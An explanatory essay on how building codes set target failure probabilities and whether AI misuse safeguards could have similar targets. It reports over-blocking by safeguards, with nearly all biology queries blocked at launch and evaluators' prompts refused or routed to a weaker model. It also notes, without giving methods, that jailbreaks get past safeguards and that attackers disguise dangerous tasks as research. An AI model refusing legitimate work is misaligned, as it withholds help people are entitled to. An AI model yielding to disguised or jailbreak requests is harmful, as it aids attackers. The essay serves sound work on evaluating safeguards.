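# Target Failure Probabilities for AI Misuse Safeguards: What Structural Engineering Codes Can Teach

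## Failure probabilities in building codes and errors in AI misuse safeguards

A target failure probability is the highest probability of a defined failure, over a stated period, that a code or an authority accepts. Structural engineers rely on such targets when they design buildings and bridges. Their codes of practice, which have legal force in many countries, accept that structures can fail. Code writers choose a small probability of failure and use it to set the loads and safety margins that designers must use.

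Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. They try to stop people from using the systems for harm, such as planning a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Their safeguards sometimes let harmful requests through and sometimes refuse legitimate users. It is an open question whether explicit targets could be set for these errors, as they are for the collapse of a building.

### Why buildings have an accepted probability of failure

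No structure can be absolutely safe, because loads and material strengths vary. Nobody can specify the heaviest load that a floor will ever bear, or the weakest concrete that a supplier will ever deliver. Even where such limits exist, designing for them would usually cost far too much. Some engineers and some of the public still believe in absolute safety. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (Thoft-Christensen, 2007) attributes this belief to high safety factors and a shortage of feedback. Because most structures never collapse, nobody learns how much strength they had in reserve.

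A designer can always make a structure safer by spending more. Assuming a load 20% higher than before, for example, generally makes the beams and columns larger and heavier, which raises the cost and lowers the probability of failure. Another 20% has the same kind of effect, but according to Thoft-Christensen, absolute safety would take infinite resources. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that has done preparatory work for structural codes since 1972, therefore treats the required level of safety as something to optimise. In JCSS's *Target Reliability*, the designer weighs the cost of putting more material in the right places against the reduction in expected loss.

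An example adapted from Thoft-Christensen shows what the probability refers to. A column holds up six floors of an office building. The load on each floor changes every hour, independently of the other floors, and is at its maximum 1% of the time. The column can carry every combination of loads except all six floors being at their maximum at once. The chance of that in any given hour is 0.01 to the sixth power, or one in a trillion. There are about 438,000 hours in fifty years, so the chance that the column fails within that time is about four in ten million. Thoft-Christensen judges that thickening the column to cover this last combination would be irrational and uneconomic.

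In this example, the point at which the load exceeds the column's strength is a *limit state*, which ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015) defines as the state beyond which a structure no longer satisfies the design criteria. The four in ten million is the *failure probability*, the chance that the structure passes the limit state. (Engineers often restate it on another scale, the reliability index.) The fifty years are the *reference period*, the time over which the probability applies. The failure probability means little without a reference period. For the same column over one year, it is about one in 114 million. Engineers can leave the period out only when load and strength both stay constant, as when a structure carries only its own weight.

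The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that the floors fill up independently. If a single cause filled all six at once, the column would carry its worst-case load as often as any one floor is full, which is 1% of hours, or nearly 90 hours a year. The example also treats the column's strength as fixed, whereas real columns vary. *Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025), a lecture on reliability-based design, defines the failure probability more generally as the probability that demand exceeds capacity.

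Collapse is only one thing that can go wrong with a building. JCSS's *Principles of limit state design* divides limit states into two categories:

- Ultimate limit states concern the most that a structure can carry or how far it can deform. Overturning and the rupture of a beam belong here, and the damage is almost always irreversible.
- Serviceability limit states concern normal use. A floor may crack, or vibrate enough to make people uncomfortable, while the building stays sound. Some of these failures end when their cause ends.

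A building therefore has several limit states, and its designer has to consider each one. Calling the building "safe" would not specify which failure the designer had in mind.

A figure like four in ten million expresses a degree of belief, given what engineers know about loads, materials and their own models, and it serves as a basis for decisions. JCSS cautions that a probability in structural design is not necessarily an observable frequency, as it is with dice. At best it is an estimate of the true frequency, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A code writer can use such a figure without having watched millions of columns for fifty years, but its accuracy is limited by the knowledge behind it.

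The actual risk from structures in well-regulated countries is small. Thoft-Christensen reports that structural failures killed about 14 people a year in the United Kingdom in the early 1970s, around half of them during construction. Most people spend at least 70% of their lives indoors, yet Thoft-Christensen separately puts the average person's risk of death from this exposure to structures at only about one in ten million per year.

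### How developers try to stop misuse of an AI system

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three types. System safeguards stop a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people away from the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time.

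Developers usually combine several measures. In September 2026, OpenAI described layers of trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. *Refusal training* teaches the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing login credentials as an example.

A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. An input classifier examines what goes into the main model, and an output classifier examines what comes out. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it launched in June 2026 and temporarily suspended. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A block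 can also occur partway through an answer.

Other measures apply to the user rather than the request. A developer can ban an account after detecting abuse. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a digest of an OpenAI post, mentions disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, and taking steps to stop the user from opening new ones. Developers can also use identity checks to give vetted users more access than the public. Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work, approved users see fewer refusals on certain models, while others keep the standard safeguards. Some specialised models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, are open only to approved users. Some safeguards remain after approval, and users have to switch the looser setting on.

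People who want harmful help look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting that get past safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

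Instead of refusing a flagged request, a system can pass it to a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*. At its launch, Fable 5 fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and can switch back, though the same request may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic argues that this is far better for users than a refusal, and for many questions it probably is. It was less useful to people who needed to test Fable 5 itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article on deeplearning.ai, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or a weaker model answered them.

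### The two errors

Every time a safeguard lets a request through or stops it, one of four things happens.

| | The system gives its full answer | The system refuses or falls back |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Missed harm | Correct block |
| **Legitimate request** | Correct answer | False refusal |

A *missed harm*, or false negative, is harmful help that the safeguards should have stopped but did not. A *false refusal*, or false positive, is a legitimate request that the system blocks or sends to a weaker model. If someone asks Fable 5 to explain a blood test and a weaker model answers instead, that counts as a false refusal, even if the answer is good.

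Better classifiers reduce both missed harms and false refusals, but a classifier that has only the text cannot eliminate them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants to exploit it. If a hundred people send those exact words and one is an intruder, a safeguard that works from the words alone must treat all hundred alike. It can either miss the one harmful request or wrongly refuse the 99 harmless ones. Identity checks can help because they add information that the request does not contain.

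Legitimate biology often involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and explains how the company chose between blocking legitimate queries and allowing harmful ones. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many legitimate users would suffer, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

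In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The drop was mainly in everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

The figures Anthropic published with this change cover only harmless requests. For harmful requests, it gave no number and said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The launch figure, fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, is not a false refusal rate because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Neither the launch figure nor those published with the change are targets in the engineering sense, meaning limits fixed in advance that the safeguards must meet.

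### Could a safeguard have a target?

Setting a target for either error would require answering three questions, the first of which is what counts as failure. For the column, failure meant that load exceeded strength. For a safeguard, it might mean a single harmful answer, an answer that gives an attacker real help, or an attack that follows from that help, and these could differ enormously in frequency.

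The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks how to measure the effectiveness of safeguards and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. Other industries routinely set criteria for acceptable risk as part of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that such criteria cannot yet draw on a stable scientific consensus for the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

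A developer knows its own safeguards best, but its interest in selling the product could bias its assessment of them. The AI Security Institute recommends that outside parties either gather evidence about the safeguards or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in publishing the resulting justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Attackers adapt to safeguards, unlike wind, which is no more likely to strike a building where its walls are weak. This difference from structural engineering bears on all three questions. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors already know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The AI Security Institute expects new methods of evasion to appear after a system's release, and more people to try them. Anthropic even charges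 for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, and tells customers that this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

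## How structural codes calculate and state a target

Engineers calculate the failure probability of a structural member, such as a beam or a column, from two uncertain quantities. These are the load on the member, S, and its resistance, R, which is the largest load it can carry. The member fails when R is less than S, so its failure probability is P(R < S).

### From load and resistance to a probability

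Beams made to the same drawing differ a little in strength, and the heaviest load in fifty years differs from one building to the next. Each quantity has a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. The calculation is simplest when R and S are independent and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

The first step is to subtract the load from the resistance. The result, R − S, is the safety margin, and failure means that the margin is negative. Its mean is the mean of R minus the mean of S. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances, because uncertainty about either quantity adds to uncertainty about the margin. Dividing the mean margin by its standard deviation gives the reliability index, β:

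β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. The failure probability is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean, which engineers write as Φ(−β). An index of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 740, and an index of 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

Suppose a beam's resistance has a mean of 150 kilonewtons, its load has a mean of 75, and both have a standard deviation of 15. The mean margin is 75 and its standard deviation is √(225 + 225), or about 21.2. That makes β about 3.5 and the failure probability about 2 in 10,000. If the designer picks a beam with a mean resistance 10 percent higher, at 165, β rises to about 4.2 and the failure probability falls by a factor of about 18, to about 1 in 100,000.

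Many loads and strengths do not follow a bell curve. A common alternative is the lognormal distribution, which never falls below zero and has a longer upper tail. Bean, Maguire and colleagues, in *The 2020 National Snow Load Study*, give a formula that engineers use for this case:

β = ln(mean R / mean S) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

Each V is a standard deviation divided by its mean. For the first beam the two values are 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a β of about 3.1 and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. This probability is nearly five times the earlier one, even though the means and standard deviations are the same.

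Real calculations are just as sensitive. Croce, Formichi and Landi (2022), in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, recalculated β for a two-storey steel frame under three assumptions about the distribution of wind speeds. The assumption that made extreme winds most likely gave a significantly lower β than the other two. They conclude that β is a relative measure of safety that depends strongly on the starting assumptions. Two engineers can compare their results with the same target only if they agree on those assumptions.

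### The targets in ASCE 7

In the United States, the targets appear in ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*. The International Building Code adopts the standard by reference, and the current edition is ASCE 7-22.

The targets depend first on a building's *risk category*, which reflects how serious its failure would be. Category II contains most homes, offices and factories. According to Showalter and Hyde (2024), in *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*, Category I includes ground-mounted solar panels that serve only houses and similar small residential buildings, Category III includes most buildings for more than 5,000 people, and Category IV includes hospitals with emergency surgery.

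The targets also depend on how a member fails and whether the failure spreads through the building. A steel beam may sag for some time before it gives way, which warns the people underneath, while a brittle connection may snap without warning. Each cell in the table below gives the highest accepted probability of failure per year, followed by β.

| Type of failure | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
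|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor spreading | 1 in 8,000 (2.5) | 1 in 33,000 (3.0) | 1 in 80,000 (3.25) | 1 in 200,000 (3.5) |
| Sudden or spreading | 1 in 33,000 (3.0) | 1 in 200,000 (3.5) | 1 in 500,000 (3.75) | 1 in 1.4 million (4.0) |
| Sudden and spreading | 1 in 200,000 (3.5) | 1 in 1.4 million (4.0) | 1 in 4 million (4.25) | 1 in 10 million (4.5) |

These figures come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010), with two misprints corrected. They had been the unofficial basis of the load rules for many years, but ASCE first formally published them in 2010, in the commentary. In ASCE 7-22, the targets are in the first chapter of the standard itself.

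Accounts of the 2022 edition agree with the top row. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) gives the same pair of values for Category II, and STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* gives the same annual probability for Category III.

A probability of 1 in 33,000 a year is hard to picture for a single building, so Maguire and colleagues apply it to the roughly 10,000 communities in the United States. At this rate, snow should cause failures in only about one of them every three years.

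The table covers every load except earthquakes, and its probabilities are for single members. STRUCTURE magazine explains that failure here means a member begins to yield, which is far less severe than a building collapsing. The probabilities also exclude blunders in design and construction.

### One-year and fifty-year figures

If a member has the same probability p of failing each year, and the years are independent, its probability of failing at some point in fifty years is 1 − (1 − p)^50. For small p, this is close to 50p. The Category II target of 1 in 33,000 a year becomes about 0.15% over fifty years.

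Each cell of the ASCE table gives a failure probability for one year and a reliability index, β, for fifty years. A β of 3.0 corresponds to a 0.135% probability of failure over fifty years. Dividing by fifty gives 2.7 in 100,000 a year, which ASCE rounds to 3 in 100,000. Reading β = 3.0 as an annual value would therefore overstate the accepted failure rate by a factor of fifty. Maguire and colleagues put the two numbers side by side without mentioning the difference, though Bean and colleagues state that their calculation covers fifty years.

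The same conversion shows the two misprints in Modern Steel Construction, which gives 5 in 100,000 for two of the three cells where β is 3.5. Over fifty years, an index of 3.5 corresponds to a failure probability of 2.3 in 10,000, or about 5 in a million per year, which is the figure the magazine gives in the third cell.

Multiplying an annual failure probability by fifty gives a good estimate of the fifty-year probability when the main uncertainty is a load that varies independently from year to year, such as snow, but a poor one when it is the member's strength, which hardly changes after construction. A beam that has carried heavy loads for ten years is probably not one of the weak ones, so it is less likely to fail in a later year than it was in its first.

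Europe's equivalent is EN 1990, the head document of the Eurocodes. Its 2002 edition has three reliability classes and gives β for both periods, which avoids the confusion. The probabilities below are calculated from β.

| Reliability class | Typical building | β for one year | β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm building that people seldom enter | 4.2 (1 in 75,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,100) |
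| RC2 | Homes and offices | 4.7 (1 in 770,000) | 3.8 (1 in 14,000) |
| RC3 | Grandstand or concert hall | 5.2 (1 in 10 million) | 4.3 (1 in 120,000) |

In the middle row, the fifty-year probability is close to fifty times the annual one. The other two rows fit less closely.

These targets are for ultimate limit states, which are dangerous failures such as collapse. EN 1990 sets a separate target for serviceability failures, which only impair a structure's use. For those that leave permanent damage, such as a floor that stays bent, the fifty-year β is only 1.5. This corresponds to a probability of about 7%, roughly a thousand times the figure for the collapse of an ordinary building.

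For an ordinary building, the fifty-year targets are 3.8 in Europe and 3.0 in the top row of the ASCE table. Taken literally, the American target allows about 19 times as many failures. Part of that gap may come from different assumptions about loads and materials, and the American target rises to 4.0 for sudden failures that spread. Comparing ASCE's fifty-year 3.0 with the Eurocode's one-year 4.7 would inflate the ratio to about a thousand because the periods don't match. The JCSS table of targets also uses a one-year period.

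### A conditional target for earthquakes

For earthquakes, ASCE 7 instead limits the probability of collapse given that a very strong earthquake occurs. The standard defines this *maximum considered earthquake* separately for each location. In the 2010 edition, the limit on the probability of total or partial collapse in such an earthquake was 10% for ordinary buildings (Category I or II), 6% for Category III and 3% for Category IV. The software company ideCAD lists 2.5% for Category IV in documentation that also covers the 2016 edition, so the limits for the higher categories may have changed since 2010.

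A second set of limits covers failures that fall short of collapse but could kill someone, such as a piece of the structure falling. For ordinary buildings this limit was 25%.

A 10% chance of collapse sounds high, but the earthquake itself is rare. To get the overall risk, engineers take each strength of shaking, multiply its probability by the chance that the building would collapse in it, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that over fifty years a site has:

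- a 10% chance of moderately strong shaking, in which 3% of such buildings would collapse
- a 3% chance of shaking close to the maximum considered earthquake, in which 10% would collapse
- a 1% chance of something stronger still, in which 40% would collapse.

The three products are 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.4%, which add up to a 1% chance of collapse in fifty years. The overall target in ASCE 7-22 is also 1% in fifty years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. In the example, most of the risk comes from earthquakes weaker or stronger than the one in the conditional target. According to ideCAD, the 1% figure holds for most but not all locations in the United States.

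The annual figure is about seven times the 1 in 33,000 for an ordinary member under other loads, even though a building collapsing is much worse than one beam yielding. Showalter and Hyde attribute the difference to the aim of earthquake design, which is to prevent the whole system from collapsing in the maximum considered earthquake.

Engineers can check a conditional target without knowing how often the severe event occurs. This could matter for misuse safeguards, because an AI developer may not know how many capable attackers to expect but can still measure how often a specified kind of attack succeeds. To estimate the overall probability of harm, the developer would also need to estimate how often such attacks happen, just as engineers need to estimate how often earthquakes happen.

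### From a target to safety factors

Most designers never calculate a failure probability, because code writers have done it for them. For example, the load and resistance of the beam with a mean resistance of 150 and a mean load of 75 have the same scatter, so the beam is most likely to fail when the load rises and the resistance drops by the same amount, to 112.5. A code writer can turn this into a rule that 0.75 times the mean resistance must be at least 1.5 times the mean load. A designer who follows the rule for a mean load of 75 will choose a beam with a mean resistance of 150, which has a β of about 3.5, without needing to calculate β.

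The multipliers are called partial factors because each one covers part of the uncertainty. They are right only for the scatter the code writer assumed. If the load's standard deviation were 30 instead of 15, the rule would still produce the same beam, but β would be about 2.2 and the failure probability about 1 in 80.

Actual codes apply the factors to standardised values instead of means. In the Eurocode, the standard strength of a material is one that about 95% of samples exceed. Croce and colleagues list the usual factors. The designer multiplies permanent loads, such as the weight of the floor, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.50, then divides the standard strength by 1.50 for concrete, 1.15 for reinforcing bars and 1.00 for structural steel. Concrete has the largest factor because its strength varies most. A floor beam with a permanent load of 10 and a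 variable load of 5 must be able to carry 1.35 × 10 + 1.50 × 5 = 21. If the beam would fail by the concrete crushing, its standard strength must be at least 1.50 × 21 = 31.5.

A building designed with the factors can still fall short of the target. EN 1990 offers three ways of combining the loads and leaves the choice to each country. Of the 24 countries that Croce and colleagues examined, 13 had chosen the basic formula, five had chosen a second option that requires less strength in some cases, and one had chosen a third that can require even less. The other five let the designer choose between the first two. Croce and colleagues calculated that structures designed with the basic formula commonly reached the target. The second option could give a lower β, and the third gave a much lower one, especially in heavy structures that mostly carry their own weight.

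### From a target to a load on a map

American snow loads had a similar problem. Until ASCE 7-22, designers took the snow load that a site exceeds once in fifty years on average and multiplied it by 1.6. A 1980 study had derived the factor by averaging the snow records of eight places. But the fifty-year load is a poor guide to rarer events. Bean and colleagues compare two typical snowfall patterns, one in which the hundred-year load is 36% above the twenty-year load and one in which it is 83% above. A single factor makes roofs stronger than necessary in the first kind of place and too weak in the second. Earlier research in Colorado had found the rule conservative in the mountains and unsafe on the eastern plains.

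For ASCE 7-22, Bean and colleagues calculated a separate load for each of nearly 8,000 measuring stations. They imagined the same building everywhere, a heated flat roof on a steel beam, and worked backwards from the target:

1. Guess a design snow load for the site, and size the beam exactly as the code would require for that load.
2. Simulate fifty years by drawing at random the heaviest snow on the ground, the fraction of it that stays on the roof, the weight of the roof and the actual strength of the beam.
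3. Do this a million times, and count how often the load exceeds the strength.
4. If a Category II building fails more than 1,349 times, raise the guess and start again.

The limit of 1,349 in a million is equivalent to β = 3.0. The limits for Categories I, III and IV are 6,209, 577 and 232 in a million. Once a station's load meets the limit, that load goes on the map, and a further calculation gives the loads for places between stations.

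Baltimore had one of the larger changes. Its snow usually melts between storms, but snow from a few big storms could pile up in an unusually cold winter. The old map had a ground snow load of 25 pounds per square foot, which was then multiplied by 1.6 to get 40. The new map has 60, with no further factor.

A designer there now takes 70% of the ground load as the load on a flat roof, which gives 42 pounds per square foot. If the roof weighs 15, the designer multiplies that by 1.2 and adds the result, for a total of 60. The old rules gave a total of 46, so the load has gone up by 30%. Finally, the designer may count on only 90% of the steel beam's nominal strength, so the beam needs a nominal strength of about 67. Maguire and colleagues estimate that the change adds about 1% to the total cost of a metal building in Baltimore.

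Codes treat wind and flood loads in a similar way. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Determining Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, recommended wind speeds that a site exceeds once in 300, 700, 1,700 or 3,000 years on average, depending on the risk category. Designers look the speed up on a map or in a free online tool. The 700-year wind has a 7% chance of occurring within fifty years, but a building designed for it has a lower chance of failing, closer to the target, because most beams are stronger than the design rules assume. For floods, a 2023 supplement to ASCE 7-22 replaced the 100-year event with the 500-year one, according to Stormwater's *ASCE updates ASCE/SEI 7-22 standard to protect against 500-year flood events* (2023).

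Since 2010, ASCE 7 has allowed engineers to depart from the factors if they show by analysis or testing that the structure is at least as reliable as one that follows the usual rules, and if the local authority agrees. Building codes had long allowed alternative designs that protected the public equally well, but had never defined "equally well". The published targets gave engineers and officials a number to judge it by.

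Short snow records limit the accuracy of the mapped loads. An average of one failure in 30,000 years is far too rare to observe in these records, and Maguire and colleagues note that all of them are well under 150 years long and many are under 50. Bean and colleagues also left out some of the uncertainty that comes from short records. Including it would have raised the design load wherever measurements were scarce, even if the snow there was no more dangerous than elsewhere.

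Later recalculations found that designs for snow fell short of their earlier reliability targets. In 1988 the engineer Richard Bennett repeated the 1980 calculation with revised rules for snow on roofs and found a β of about 2.5 instead of 3.0. With a less favourable model of the snow itself, β fell well below 2.0. Bennett suggested that restoring β to 3.0 could require a snow load factor as high as 4.6, but the factor stayed at 1.6 for more than thirty years.

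## How code writers choose and justify the number

Bennett measured American snow loads against a β of 3.0, a target that came from older buildings. In 1980, a group of engineers calculated how reliable ordinary American designs already were and used the results as targets for new ones, a method called *calibration*. Code writers can also justify a target by weighing the cost of extra safety against the losses it prevents, or by limiting the risk to people's lives.

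### Calibration to past practice

Structural codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970, according to *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023). A designer might instead keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of its yield stress, a safety factor of 5/3. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, points out that nobody knew such a structure's risk of failure. The factor was a judgement based on experience, and such factors had generally fallen gradually over the past century.

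Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two colleagues quantified these judgements in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion* (1980), a report for the National Bureau of Standards. They used statistics on loads and strengths to calculate β for typical beams, columns and walls that followed the 1979 rules for steel, concrete, timber, masonry and aluminium. They then looked for a representative β for each kind of load.

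| Loads on the member | Representative β | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| The building's own weight, with people and furniture or with snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| The same with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| The same with an earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

They used these values as targets and derived load factors to meet them, including the factor of 1.6 for snow. The factors entered the national load standard in 1982. Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (1982) published their assessment of existing designs in *Probability Based Load Criteria*.

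The team kept the old level of safety because engineers broadly agreed that common designs were satisfactory, and because they thought codes should change cautiously. Calibration also keeps the comparison between old and new designs roughly fair. If an assumption makes every β too low, it lowers the target too, because the target is the β of the old designs.

A drawback of calibration is that it preserves past habits, whether or not anyone would choose them today. Older codes allowed stresses to be a third higher under wind load, which is one reason the wind target is lower. The National Bureau of Standards team thought the gap might not be real, because their calculation ignored how cladding and neighbouring members share the wind load. They kept the lower value because it did not seem to have caused problems in buildings, and left the profession to decide whether to justify the gap or close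 it.

The earthquake target has a similar history. Under the old rules, a typical steel beam had a β of 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles, where earthquakes are the greater danger. The target of 1.75 is halfway between. The load factors also reflect what engineers were used to. The calculations supported a factor of about 1.1 for a building's own weight, but the team chose 1.2 because they doubted the profession would accept anything so low.

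Past practice also doesn't supply a single number. In the existing designs, β ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls, which corresponds to fifty-year failure probabilities from 1 in 15 to less than 1 in 700 billion. Ditlevsen, in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* (1997), calls calibration the only practicable and politically reasonable method, but finds it unclear which of the existing levels should become the target. Ditlevsen also works backwards from a target to the cost of failure that would make it the best choice. Two about equally defensible ways of setting up this calculation can give costs that differ by several orders of magnitude, so a calibrated target reveals little about how much society would pay to prevent a collapse.

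Reliability still varies widely among designs that follow European codes. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) calculated β for 810 design cases. With the usual factors and the basic formula for combining loads, the average was 3.74, close to the fifty-year target of 3.8, but β ranged from 2.4 (a failure probability of about 1 in 120) to 4.5 (about 1 in 290,000).

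Much of this scatter comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for wind, snow, and the weight of people and furniture, although some of these loads vary more than others. Köhler and colleagues tried separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture, and lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. They conclude that the inherited rules use materials inefficiently, though they note that nobody has reported higher failure rates in countries that chose the weaker formulas.

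A low failure rate is good evidence that a code is safe enough, but much weaker evidence about whether it is stricter than necessary. The public also never agreed to a β of 3.0, and people used the buildings without knowing the number.

NIST adds that judgement based on experience works well only while a technology is stable or changes slowly. Calibration needs designs that people have used long enough to find satisfactory. AI misuse safeguards are only a few years old and change with each new model, so they offer much less to calibrate against.

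### Weighing the cost of safety against the losses

A cost calculation can produce a target without relying on past practice. Suppose a building costs C to construct, and a collapse would cost another 3C in damage and other losses. The simplest acceptable design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year. Each extra 0.5% of C the designer spends makes this probability ten times smaller.

At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.3% of C per year. If the owner always rebuilds after a collapse, this loss continues indefinitely. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the present value of all these losses is 0.3% divided by 0.03, or 10% of C. Each tenfold cut in the probability cuts this amount tenfold.

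| Annual probability of collapse | Expected losses | Extra cost of safety | Total | Total if each cut costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1.5% | 1.51% | 15.01% |

The total is lowest at 1 in 100,000. A further cut would cost 0.5% of C and prevent losses worth only 0.09% of C. If each cut costs 5% of C instead, the total is lowest at 1 in 10,000.

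When safety is cheap, setting a target that is too strict is a much smaller mistake than setting one that is too lenient. In the example with cuts at 0.5%, choosing a probability a hundred times too small adds 0.9% of C to the total, while choosing one a hundred times too large adds 8.9%. A code writer who is unsure of the figures therefore has a reason to choose the stricter target. This advantage disappears with cuts at 5%.

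Vrouwenvelder gives a formula for the exact minimum. Let X be some feature of the design, such as the thickness of a column, and let each unit of X cost C₁. If the annual failure probability falls exponentially as X increases, P = exp(−X/a), then the total cost is lowest when

P = a × C₁ / (n × C_f)

Here C_f is the cost of a failure and n is the number of years over which losses count, effectively about 33 with discounting at 3%. Increasing X by a divides the probability by 2.7 and costs a × C₁. In the example, that cost is about 0.22% of C, which puts the exact optimum at about 1 in 46,000. The optimal probability is proportional to the cost of that reduction divided by the cost of failure.

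The JCSS bases its target table on such calculations. The table gives the highest acceptable annual probability of reaching an ultimate limit state, followed by β.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 (3.1) | 1 in 2,000 (3.3) | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) |
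| Small | 1 in 100,000 (4.2) | 1 in 200,000 (4.4) | 1 in 1 million (4.7) |

JCSS chooses the column by adding the construction cost to the direct cost of a failure and dividing the sum by the construction cost. A ratio below 2 means minor consequences, as for a silo or a mast. Offices and apartment buildings have ratios between 2 and 5, and theatres, hospitals and main bridges between 5 and 10. The building in the example has a ratio of 4, which puts it in the middle column. The middle cell, 1 in 100,000, is the target for the most common design situation. EN 1990's one-year β of 4.7 for homes and offices corresponds to a failure probability about ten times lower.

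The table does not cover structures with a ratio above 10 whose failure would also be very costly in absolute terms. JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis for these and warns that the analysis may show the structure should not be built.

Each cell covers a whole class of buildings. In *Target Reliability II*, Köhler (2025) describes the choice of β as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer picks a β, chance determines which building someone will design, the designer sizes it to meet that β, and chance then determines the actual loads and strengths. The best β has the lowest expected cost across the class, so it will be somewhat too strict for some buildings and too loose for others.

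Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* reports that most national codes do not explicitly consider the cost of safety. EN 1990 tells users to consider how a structure fails, the consequences, public aversion to failure and the cost of reducing the risk. But Köhler's *Calibration* (2020) observes that EN 1990's classes depend only on the consequences.

The cost of safety can greatly change the target failure probability, even within one building. The bolts and welds that connect steel members are cheap compared with the damage if they fail. An early proposal for steel design therefore set the failure probability for connections about 300 times lower than for members, though the National Bureau of Standards report calls the size of that gap arbitrary.

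### Sudden failures, existing structures and very uncertain loads

A sudden failure does more harm than a gradual one because people have no time to leave. If a warning would have saved nine people out of ten, a collapse without one kills ten times as many. If deaths account for most of the harm, the best target failure probability is therefore about ten times lower.

Nordic guidelines from 1978, which Vrouwenvelder reproduces, set a higher β for materials that fail more suddenly. For failures with serious consequences, the β was 3.7 (about 1 in 10,000 a year) if the material gains strength as it stretches, 4.2 (1 in 75,000) if it stretches without gaining strength, and 4.7 (1 in 770,000) if it is brittle. The JCSS table has no separate column for sudden failure, but JCSS also recommends a higher β for members that would collapse without warning.

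For an existing structure, JCSS recommends a lower β because strengthening it usually costs much more than making a new design stronger. Thickening a column at the design stage takes some extra concrete and steel. In an occupied building, the owner may also have to move tenants out, support the floors above and cut into finished walls. That could raise the cost of the same reduction in failure probability from 0.5% of C to 5%, which in the worked example moves the best target from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A structure with a life of less than about ten years can also have a lower β.

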